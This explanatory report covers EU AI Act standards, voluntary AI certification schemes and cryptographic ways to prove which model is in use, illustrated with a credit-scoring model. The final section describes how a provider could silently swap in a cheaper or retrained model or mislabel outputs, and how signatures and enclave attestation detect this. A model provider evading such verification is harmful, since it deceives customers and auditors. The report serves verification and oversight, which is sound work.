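The Commission starts by sending a request to the European standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Once they have adopted a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if it finds that the standard reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. From then on, anyone who follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's FAQ, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

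Suppose a cited standard on accuracy called for testing on at least 10,000 independent cases and adding a margin for chance (no such standard exists). A company that had done this could show the authority its test report and refer to the standard. If the authority still considered the model too inaccurate, it would have to prove that. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the company could choose a different test, but it would then have to explain why that test was good enough.

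The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses, and only providers that follow the standard. Under internal control, the provider also decides whether it has followed the standard. A lender that reads "presumed to conform" in a brochure is therefore still relying on the software company's word about its own work. With a standard, though, the company has committed itself to something specific enough for an authority, or the lender's own auditors, to check.

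### What EN 18286 covers

The first standard to complete this process is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, control over a system's life cycle, and documentation, and links it to Article 17 in particular. The standard applies to every sector. It covers how a provider organises its work, so the document's claim that "This standard changes everything" is an overstatement. The standard can require a provider to have a procedure for setting an accuracy target, testing against it and recording who approved the release. But a provider could follow that procedure perfectly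 with a target of 70% and sell a bad model. A regulator would then have to rely on the requirements for the system itself, for which the standards are unfinished.

Even for quality management, EN 18286 does not cover every legal requirement. Each harmonised standard for the Act has an annex that matches legal requirements to its clauses. In EN 18286 this is Table ZA.1, which lists some requirements as covered, some as covered on conditions, and three rows as not covered. According to a remark in the standard, applying it does not by itself ensure that every legal requirement is met. So if the declaration for the credit-scoring model names EN 18286, the compliance officer should ask how the software company dealt with the three uncovered rows and whether it meets the conditions for the requirements that are covered conditionally.

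It is not entirely clear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, which is about the provider's organisation. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes Article 40 as creating a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which are about the system. The Commission nevertheless treats Article 17 as something a standard can cover, and the Omnibus added a sentence to Article 40 that also mentions presumption of conformity with providers' obligations. The intention to include Article 17 is clear enough, but the legal text is less explicit for EN 18286 than it would be for a standard on accuracy or human oversight.

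The European Commission decided that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which many companies already hold for their AI management system, is not a substitute for showing compliance with the AI Act. It found fundamental differences in how the standard and the Act define risk and in the purpose of the management systems they require. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a lender's lost profits count as a risk. The Act addresses risks of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A model that wrongly refuses 200 creditworthy applicants a year may pose a minor risk to the lender's objectives but a serious one to the applicants.

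A certifier could audit the software company against EN 18286 and issue a certificate, which some customers may come to expect. The Act doesn't require this certification for credit scoring, and the certificate would cover the company rather than the model.

### The standards still in draft

Luxembourg's national standards body lists the committee's main projects in *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026). In July 2026, the list still showed nine standards that bear directly on the high-risk rules as under development. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

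| Draft | Subject | A question it could help answer for the credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Which harms to applicants must the company look for? |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Can it train on loans from years of low unemployment? |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | How should it compare refusals of women and men? |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | What must it record about each score? |
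| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | What must it tell the lender? |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | How should it test whether loan officers catch wrong scores? |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | None, as the model doesn't process images |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Which attacks must it consider? |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | How should it carry out its own assessment? |

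The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. Of the main European drafts on the Luxembourg list, only the computer vision draft has "accurate" in its title. For a model that works with incomes and debts, the nearest match is an international project, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of classification and regression. An international standard can help a provider choose its tests, but it gives no presumption of conformity unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

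The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after it was adopted. At that pace, the remaining standards would need to be adopted by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the rules for credit scoring apply. Even then, providers would have almost no time to change their systems.

The delay is partly due to the quality of the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Reviewers use a checklist written for products in general, which says that tests should be reproducible and that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources. These criteria suit a product like a pressure valve, but a standard for Article 17 can hardly meet the second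 one because that article is entirely about the manufacturer.

If standards are missing or inadequate, the European Commission can write "common specifications", which give the same presumption. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so for the time being. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance might help the software company with its assessment, but it wouldn't shift the burden of proof.

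### Private standards and fundamental rights

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and much of their work is closed to the public. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts drafting AI standards, make consultants disclose their clients, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work.

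Corporate Europe Observatory bases its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The organisation concludes that the people who write the standards should be as open as other lawmakers, particularly when the rules affect fundamental rights.

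The European Commission holds that a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. It argues that drafts and minutes therefore aren't law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law. By that reasoning, the compliance officer should now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission instead of buying a copy.

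The Commission regards drafting the standards as technical work that needs people from industry, who will also be the main users. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they attend meetings and explain the law but don't write the standards. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

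The two sides disagree even about who sits on JTC 21. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. But the Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with a large technology company as a client, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know whether any are. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years and few charities can.

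Other interests are also represented, however. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group behind the quality management standard, EN 18286. Experts from the consumer organisation ANEC were involved in the standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards in every field, from toys to AI.

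The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took a middle position. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. But she asked it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions.

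The draft standard on bias affects who decides how large a difference in outcomes between groups is acceptable. Suppose the credit-scoring model rejects 5% of men and 9% of women. A committee of engineers is well placed to specify how to measure that gap and how many applications a tester needs. But whether the gap is acceptable is a question about discrimination, and the AI Act sets no numerical limit. The standard could set one, which would leave the decision to a private committee, or it could tell each provider to choose and justify its own, in which case the software company would decide and still get the presumption of conformity.

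Under the Commission's checklist, standards should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but they should not interpret the law. A standard can't do both when it sets an acceptable gap in refusals. Legislators could settle the matter by putting a limit in the Act, but a single limit for loans, hiring and exams would fit none of them well, and negotiating separate limits would take years.

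Private standards are probably unavoidable here, which strengthens the case for openness about how the committee sets them. A finished standard shows the limit the committee chose, but only the minutes would show which stricter limits it rejected and whether the objections came from a consumer group or from a company that sells credit scores. The rules on standardisation may soon change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation.

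## Certification schemes run by standards bodies and sector regulators

The AI Act lets the software company assess its own credit-scoring model, so any outside certificate for the model has to come from a voluntary scheme. Several are on sale, and most cover either the company or one product. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator has to approve an aircraft with a neural network on board before anyone can fly it.

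### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

The best-known certificate in the field, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. *AI Governance and Assurance* (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026), a set of slides for the British Standards Institution, summarises the standard. An organisation must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess its AI's risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, the AI system life cycle and suppliers.

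Companies can choose which controls to include but must justify leaving any out. If the software company includes the control on data provenance, the auditor will want to see its procedure for recording where data came from and the record for version 4.2 of the credit-scoring model. For the control on verification, the auditor will read the test plan and test report, and perhaps interview the engineer who signed the report.

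Suppose a company's test report gives a model's error rate as 8% on 10,000 loans. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who reads the report has seen that figure but hasn't rerun the test or checked whether the loans were a fair sample. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and could hardly set one, because it applies equally to hospitals, chatbot developers and banks that buy all their AI from others. If a company has 30 AI systems, the auditor will probably look at the records of only some of them. A lender therefore learns nothing about any model's error rate from the certificate, though the certificate does make it more likely that someone at the company measured one.

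In *EN 18286*, another set of BSI slides, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a test of whether an organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly. They contrast this with EN 18286, the European standard for the AI Act, under which an auditor looks for evidence on each system in a defined set. They judge that the two standards overlap most in governance and least in product controls.

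### How holders describe the certificate

BSI's clients for ISO/IEC 42001 include KPMG Australia, the Indian bank Axis and the security company Darktrace. Some holders describe the certificate carefully. Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that its certificate was for its AI management system. Amazon Web Services had announced its certificate two months earlier and listed the services it covered, including Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' models. Amazon's wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that an auditor had approved the models on Bedrock.

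Other certificate holders go further. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati quote a manager at Tonic Easy Medical who says certification means physicians can trust the system's guidance to be "reliable, accurate, and transparent". The head of Umony, whose software reviews banks' data, values being able to tell banks that "it's safe to let this system review your data". Both claims are about a product, and an audit of a management system can't support either. The rules for certifiers forbid clients from suggesting that such a certificate covers a product, but here the certifier repeats the suggestion in its own sales material.

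### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

An experienced auditor of fire safety or information security may not know what a training set is. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, addresses this by adding requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the standard sets competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a summary from Estonia's standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses particular challenges.

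The final draft, ISO/IEC (2025), has clauses on defining the scope of certification, choosing the audit team, auditing remotely, sampling a company's sites and repeating checks after the first audit. The rules on audit time may matter most. Without them, a certifier could win clients by offering a two-day audit when a competitor proposed six days, and clients of both would get similar certificates. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) lists an annex on audit time, another with sample calculations, and a third with a certificate template.

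Accreditors have only recently begun to check certifiers of AI management systems. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reports that BSI was the first certifier to pass an assessment, including a pilot programme, by Britain's accreditor, UKAS. This was announced in January 2026, two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. Certifiers that issued earlier certificates had either foreign accreditation or none, so the compliance officer should look for the accreditor's name as well as the certifier's.

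All of this makes the certificate better evidence about the company, but a lender that wants to know about the model needs a scheme that assesses the model itself.

### BSI's assessments of products

BSI has offered such a scheme, AI Performance, since before 2026. As Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati describe it, the client and BSI first agree which models and datasets to examine and whether the data are suitable. The client then sends BSI the data, the model and its reported performance figures. BSI runs its own tests, using measures partly from ISO/IEC standards on classification, bias and robustness, and checks the client's figures. Finally, it issues a report and a Confirmation Letter.

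BSI accepts models in several forms, including a spreadsheet of predictions the client has already computed. The software company could send 10,000 rows, each with the model's decision on a past loan and the actual outcome. BSI could then confirm that 92% of the decisions were right and compare the results for women and men. But without a model to run, it couldn't tell whether version 4.2 had produced those predictions. BSI can check this if it has a working model, though the client still supplies the test data. If the company left out loans its model often got wrong, BSI's figures would be correct only for the loans it received. TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme is stricter on this point because it uses independent random samples.

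The process checks reported figures, and the slides mention no minimum that a model must reach. A model that is right 60% of the time could apparently get a letter confirming that figure, which would be useful to a lender who read it. BSI says that completing the assessment also makes a client eligible for its Mark of Trust, which belongs to the same family as the Kitemark found on British smoke alarms and crash helmets. However, a lender who saw only the logo on a client's website would not learn how accurate the model is.

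In October 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported the launch of three more schemes. One tests large language models that a company has adapted for its own use, such as a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes independent tests of the outputs "against defined, measurable criteria" in realistic use cases. It also invites companies to "prove" that their model can be trusted, but no set of test prompts can prove that. Before relying on the result, a lender should ask what the criteria were, how many prompts were used and who wrote them.

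The second scheme is meant for the many AI products that need no mandatory assessment by an outside body. According to BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment*, assessors examine how effectively a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, model or module. They use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Both contain guidance rather than requirements, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a company has followed them. For the credit-scoring model, an assessor might find that the company had identified unfair refusals as a risk and had a plan to measure them. This assessment focuses more on the model than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, but the evidence is still mostly about what the company knows and does about risks.

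The third scheme covers biometric systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Under *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, BSI evaluates the technical documentation, the quality management system and the supporting evidence. According to its announcement, BSI obtained accreditation in March 2026 to assess systems for remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric traits. Accreditation alone doesn't make a certifier a notified body, so a face-recognition company should check that BSI is on the Commission's list of notified bodies before relying on its certificate for a CE marking.

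BSI's labels don't help buyers tell these services apart. The catalogue on its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Performance under "Get Certified", although AI Performance leads to a letter about reported figures. The three newer schemes are labelled "Assessment", even the biometric one, which is the only one tied to a legal requirement. The catalogue also offers a certification for AI agents under the AIUC scheme, based on an audit and tests of safety, security and reliability. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati also tell clients that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. That is wrong for credit scoring, and it could lead a software company to buy a service it doesn't need.

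### IEEE CertifAIEd and the TÜV programme

IEEE, the engineers' association, runs a programme called CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. It offers one certification for products and another for professionals who assess them. A professional's certification doesn't mean that anyone has examined their employer's model. The criteria suit many kinds of system because they deal largely with how an organisation designs and runs its AI. According to *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, that breadth leaves this programme and similar ones rather vague about which technical methods an assessor should use.

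Germany's TÜV companies will start a joint AI certification programme in 2027. According to a press release from their association, TÜV-Verband (*TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*), companies will be able to show which quality and safety requirements their AI systems meet in a specific use. A software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider of AI for care advice took part in the pilot. Hesse (2026) reports in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that the programme will have three types of assessment and that lessons from the pilot have yet to be included in the final criteria. Buyers will have to ask which type of assessment a product passed.

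### A worked example from Zurich

Few schemes publish an assessment from beginning to end. Denzel and colleagues, at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the Swiss certifier CertX, came close with a neural network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into nine diagnostic categories, such as melanoma. They trained it on a public collection of 25,331 images. They wanted a classifier resembling a product that a company might submit, not the best possible one.

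Their scheme has three levels. An objective describes what the applicant must achieve, a "means of compliance" describes how to show it, and a technical method produces the evidence. For reliability, one objective is to verify the trained model across its operational design domain, meaning all the conditions in which it should work. The means of compliance is to test the model on ideal data, then with disturbances that can occur in use, and then with several disturbances at once. For the disturbances, the researchers chose random noise from the camera's electronics and changes in brightness caused by the lighting. They set a range for each, picked levels within it, and simulated every level 1,000 times on every test image.

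Another objective is to choose measures of the model's uncertainty, because a doctor needs to know whether cases given a 90% probability of melanoma turn out to be melanoma nine times in ten. The expected calibration error groups predictions by the model's stated confidence, compares each group's confidence with the share it got right, and averages the gaps. The Brier score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true diagnosis. A perfect model scores 0 on both, and a model that gave all nine categories equal probability would have a Brier score of about 0.89.

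| Disturbance | Mean accuracy, with published 95% interval | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 0.05 | 71.3% ± 13 points | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Noise, level 0.1 | 69.7% ± 21 points | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Brightness, level 0.1 | 72.6% ± 7 points | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Brightness, level 0.2 | 71.1% ± 15 points | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Both, lower levels | 69.1% ± 29 points | 0.18 | 0.48 |
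| Both, higher levels | 67.5% ± 35 points | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Average accuracy falls by only five points from the best row to the worst, but the model's confidence becomes much less reliable. With both disturbances at the higher levels, the gap between confidence and accuracy averages 21 points. A certifier who measured only accuracy would have missed this, which is a good reason for the scheme's long list of objectives.

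The intervals are harder to interpret. The last one runs from 32.5% to 102.5%, but no model can be right more than 100% of the time. A 95% interval for the mean of 1,000 independent simulations could also extend at most about 3 points either way. The published figures probably describe how much results varied between simulations or images, which is useful to know but differs from the uncertainty in the mean. If a certificate quoted "67.5% ± 35 points", few readers would know what it meant.

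The scheme expects the applicant to set performance goals and compare the results with them, but Denzel and colleagues give no goal for accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether 67.5% is a pass. The published results cover brightness levels only up to 0.2, although they consider levels up to 0.3 realistic. They also note that some diagnoses are much rarer than others in the collection, so a respectable overall accuracy could hide many missed melanomas.

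The first transparency objective is to name who needs explanations. The researchers named physicians and the developer, but not patients. The second objective is to decide what kind of explanation each needs. Both need reasons for individual diagnoses, and the developer also needs an explanation of the whole model. The third objective is to select methods and justify the choice. The researchers selected SHAP, which here marks the parts of an image that counted for or against a diagnosis, and activation maps, which show what kind of image the network responds to most strongly.

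The evidence consists of a few images. On one melanoma, the SHAP map seemed to agree with the features doctors look for, such as an irregular border. The activation maps of a properly trained network and a badly configured one looked clearly different, which would help a developer find faults. But the objective only requires applicants to choose suitable methods and defend the choice, so they could meet it with explanations that are wrong. No physician tried to predict the network's answers from the maps. A certifier would need that kind of trial before certifying anything about the explanations, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP performed close to guessing on images. Denzel and colleagues acknowledge a lack of research on how to measure explanations.

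*AI Assessment in Practice*, a later description by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, lists 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. The objectives include 62 for human oversight, 36 for reliability, 29 for transparency, five for cybersecurity and two for safety. The applicant proposes a risk level for its system, and the certifier checks it. The certifier then copies a master list of objectives into a project for that client and assesses the system against each means of compliance. The researchers examined 95 technical methods and tried the workflow on the skin classifier and on a system that detects vehicles on construction sites.

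The scheme didn't yet cover fairness or data privacy, so the credit-scoring model could have met all 139 objectives while refusing far more women than men. Forster and colleagues explain that there are no universally accepted measures of fairness, and that large language models will need new requirements and methods because their behaviour depends so much on context.

### Singapore's toolkit without a certificate

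Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, took another approach with AI Verify, which it introduced in 2022 and made open-source a year later. A company runs the software on its own computers with its own test data. The software measures fairness, robustness and how much each input influences the output, for models that work with tables or images. The company also answers questions about its procedures and points to supporting documents. The software compiles the test results and answers into a report. A separate toolkit, Moonshot, tests language models.

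AI Verify has no pass mark, and IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. A report might show that a system refuses men and women at different rates, but readers have to judge whether the gap is acceptable. A company that publishes such a report about its own model is making a declaration, so advertising the model as "Verified with AI Verify" would be misleading.

The weakness is that the company picks the test data and can withhold an unflattering report. But the testing software is free and public, so the lender can run the same tests on its own loan records if the company lets it use the model. For a lender with good records and a competent analyst, those results would be better evidence than most of the certificates on sale.

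### How aviation regulators approve machine learning

Aviation regulators set requirements according to the damage a failure could do. If failure of a function could destroy a large aircraft, European and American rules call for the probability of that failure to be about one in a billion per flight hour or less. For a failure that mainly adds to the crew's workload, the limit is about one in 100,000. The manufacturer uses the severity to assign an assurance level, which determines how much evidence it has to produce. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, software at the most critical level has to meet 71 objectives, while software at the lowest level that has any objectives has to meet 26.

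Tests alone can't support the strictest figure. By the rule of three, they would have to cover about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Engineers rely instead on redundancy, analysis and a strictly controlled development process, in which they trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Such tracing fails for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils.

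The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tries to close this gap with what it calls learning assurance. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the manufacturer first describes the conditions in which the network has to work, including weather, light and types of runway. It then shows that the training and test data cover those conditions, documents the training, and tests the finished network on data not used in training. Engineers then convert the network for the aircraft's computer and test it again there, since the conversion can change its output. The pilots or another system must also be able to handle the network's errors. The ZHAW researchers treat EASA's guidance as one of the main models for their scheme.

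Approval applies to a network with fixed weights, because every test and analysis in the file describes one set of weights. EASA's guidance excludes systems that go on learning in service, and the US Federal Aviation Administration makes a similar distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. A manufacturer can retrain the network on the ground, but then has to show that the new version is safe. US medical device regulators are more flexible and can approve some changes in advance.

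Aviation's rules for machine learning are still incomplete. EASA published its first guidance in 2021, for systems that assist a human, and extended it in 2024 to systems that work more closely with a human. In November 2025 it invited comments on a proposal for formal specifications. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in late 2025, and covers networks that engineers train before use and then freeze.

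Certifiers of other AI could copy aviation's practice of requiring more evidence where a failure would do more harm, although its full method would be expensive for a credit-scoring model, whose errors are less severe than a plane crash. The AI Act classes a model that decides on €300 loans for telephones and one that decides on mortgages as equally high-risk, although wrongly refusing a mortgage does much more harm. A scheme for lenders could require larger samples and independent test data for mortgages, and accept less for telephone loans.

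The table sets out what each scheme entitles its holder to claim.

| Scheme | Object | Main evidence | Issuer | What the document supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | Documents, interviews, sampled records | A certifier, ideally accredited | "Our management of AI meets the standard" |
| BSI AI Performance | A model or dataset | Tests on the client's data | BSI | "BSI confirmed these reported figures" |
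| BSI assessment of language models | A language model adapted for one use | Tests of its outputs | BSI | "BSI measured these results on these criteria" |
| BSI AI risk management | One AI product | Review of how the company handles its risks | BSI | "BSI assessed how we manage this product's risks" |
| BSI biometric assessment | A high-risk biometric system | Technical file and quality management system | BSI, which needs designation for assessments under the Act | "The system meets the AI Act's requirements" |
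| IEEE CertifAIEd for products | An AI product and the processes around it | Assessment against ethical criteria | A certifier in IEEE's programme | "The product meets these IEEE criteria" |
| ZHAW and CertX | An AI system | Documents and technical tests for each objective | CertX | "The system meets the objectives assessed" |
| AI Verify | A model and the company's procedures | The company's own tests and answers | No certifier | "We ran these tests and got these results" |
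| Aviation approval | An aircraft or its equipment, including the network | Safety analysis, development records and tests | The aviation regulator | "This design is approved for this use" |

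## Showing that the certified model is the one in use

An aviation regulator approves a network with one fixed set of weights, and an airline has those weights on board. A lender often has much less evidence of which model it is using. If the credit-scoring model runs on the software company's servers, the lender sends in an application and gets back a number such as 0.07. Even if a laboratory has tested version 4.2 thoroughly, the lender cannot tell from the number whether version 4.2 produced it.

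The company might be running a different model by accident, because it retrained the certified one or an employee loaded the wrong file. It might also be doing so to save money. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways that providers of language models can cut their spending, such as sending some requests to a smaller model, skipping layers, or storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization). Customers are unlikely to notice, because it can be hard to judge a model's accuracy from its answers, as Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*.

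*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. With such proof, an auditor could tell whether third parties had evaluated the running version or an earlier one. Engineers have four mechanisms for providing it. The least demanding is a signature on a file, and the most demanding is a mathematical proof for every answer.

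### Hashes and signatures

A certificate's fingerprint of the weights is usually a cryptographic hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A hash doesn't show who vouches for the file, so the company adds a digital signature. It signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

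The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a specification for signing models, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, IBM, Microsoft and others. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool hashes every file in the model and lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. The company signs the manifest. A lender that downloads the model runs the tool again to recompute the hashes and check the signature. According to OpenSSF, the tool works with any model format and size, and the signer can use its own key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an identity such as an email address. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models which IBM address the signature should belong to.

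All this adds very little work, since hashing a model takes far less computation than testing it. The lender has to trust that the company signed the right files and kept its private key secret. The lender also needs a reliable way to learn which key or address belongs to the company.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes signed models as "tamper resistant", but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate. Anyone with access to the file can still change the weights, although a lender that checks the signature will notice. A signature therefore doesn't justify the software company's advertised claim of tamper resistance. It also doesn't help a lender that never receives the file.

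The industry coalition C2PA developed signed records, called Content Credentials, that show where photographs and videos come from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies them to models. A model's credential gives the model's type, links to its files and includes their hashes. A fine-tuned model's credential lists two "ingredients", the original model and the fine-tuning data. A lender could then see that a certificate covers only the original.

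An output can also carry a credential naming the model that produced it. The software company could attach one to every score, but because it would fill in the credential itself, it could write "version 4.2" on a score from another version. The lender would then have a signed false statement, which would be useful in court but wouldn't prove which model ran.

### Records of components and training data

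A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it and on its training data. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, usually in one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. The bill for the lender's system might include the library that reads payslips, with its version and hash. If someone finds a fault in that library, the lender can quickly tell whether its system is affected.

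In a draft specification for internet standards, Sharif objects that both formats describe a model's origins without cryptographic verification. C2PA similarly points out that an SPDX 2.3 file has no signature, so an attacker who replaces a component can also replace its hash in the list. C2PA's solution is to sign the list with a Content Credential. This takes little computation, but someone has to write the record and keep it up to date.

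The lender still has to trust whoever wrote the signed record. Suppose it states that the company trained version 4.2 on 400,000 loans, and includes the hash of that dataset. The hash prevents the company from later presenting a different dataset as the original, but it doesn't show that the training algorithm used all of those loans and no others, or that they resemble the lender's customers. C2PA suggests that statistical analysis of the recorded training and test sets could "prove" that they represent the real world. An analyst can compare the sets with each other, but needs data from outside the record to check whether they represent the real world.

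Cryptographers are working on ways to prove that a company trained a model on a particular dataset. Balan and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2025 and knew of no system that combined them to cover every step from raw data to a model's output.

### Attestation from trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor isolates the program and encrypts its memory, so even the owner of the server shouldn't be able to read or alter it. The processor also hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the hardware, producing a signed report called an attestation. The lender checks the signature with the processor maker's public key and compares the hashes with those in the certificate.

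Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that uses enclaves both for testing a model and for running it afterwards. They set six security goals:

- The attestation identifies the model's weights and code.
- It ties the results to an approved version of the audit.
- The weights and the test data stay confidential.
- Anyone can inspect the published hashes and rebuild the enclave's software.
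- Each user's session starts with empty memory.
- Users can verify that an answer came from the audited model.

In the audit, the provider and the auditor first check that the enclave is genuine. The provider then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and test data. Neither can see what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall result in a public log, with an attestation that links that result to the hashes of the model and the test.

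To use the model, the provider loads it into a new enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. For the credit-scoring model, the lender would send an encrypted application and get back a score, with an attestation that links the application, the score, the model and its audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro Enclaves can't use graphics processors, and memory was limited, so they quantized the weights to 4 bits. The table compares the enclave with ordinary processors and with a graphics processor that ran the model at 16 bits. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

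| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores. The paper's introduction says it cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but that ratio matches the ordinary four-core set-up, and the prices in the table put the enclave at about 48 times. Most of the difference comes from not using a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with graphics processors that support enclaves. Even an enclave without a graphics processor would be fast enough for the credit-scoring model, because a network with a few million weights needs very little computation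 per applicant.

If a model is too large for the audit enclave, the design lets the provider quantize it in an enclave, have the smaller version audited and deploy the full one. An attestation shows that the smaller version was derived from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the smaller model as a valid approximation, but in their experiment accuracy differed by 7.5 points between the two set-ups, partly because they also had different context sizes. A certificate should therefore specify which version the auditor tested.

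The lender also has to trust the chip maker. According to Song, this includes trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Researchers have broken enclaves before. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to withstand attackers with physical access to the server, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chips protect against in this mode. This exclusion matters when the party under suspicion owns the server. The provider could repeat the audit on chips from several makers so that the lender could choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any of the chips could then leak the weights.

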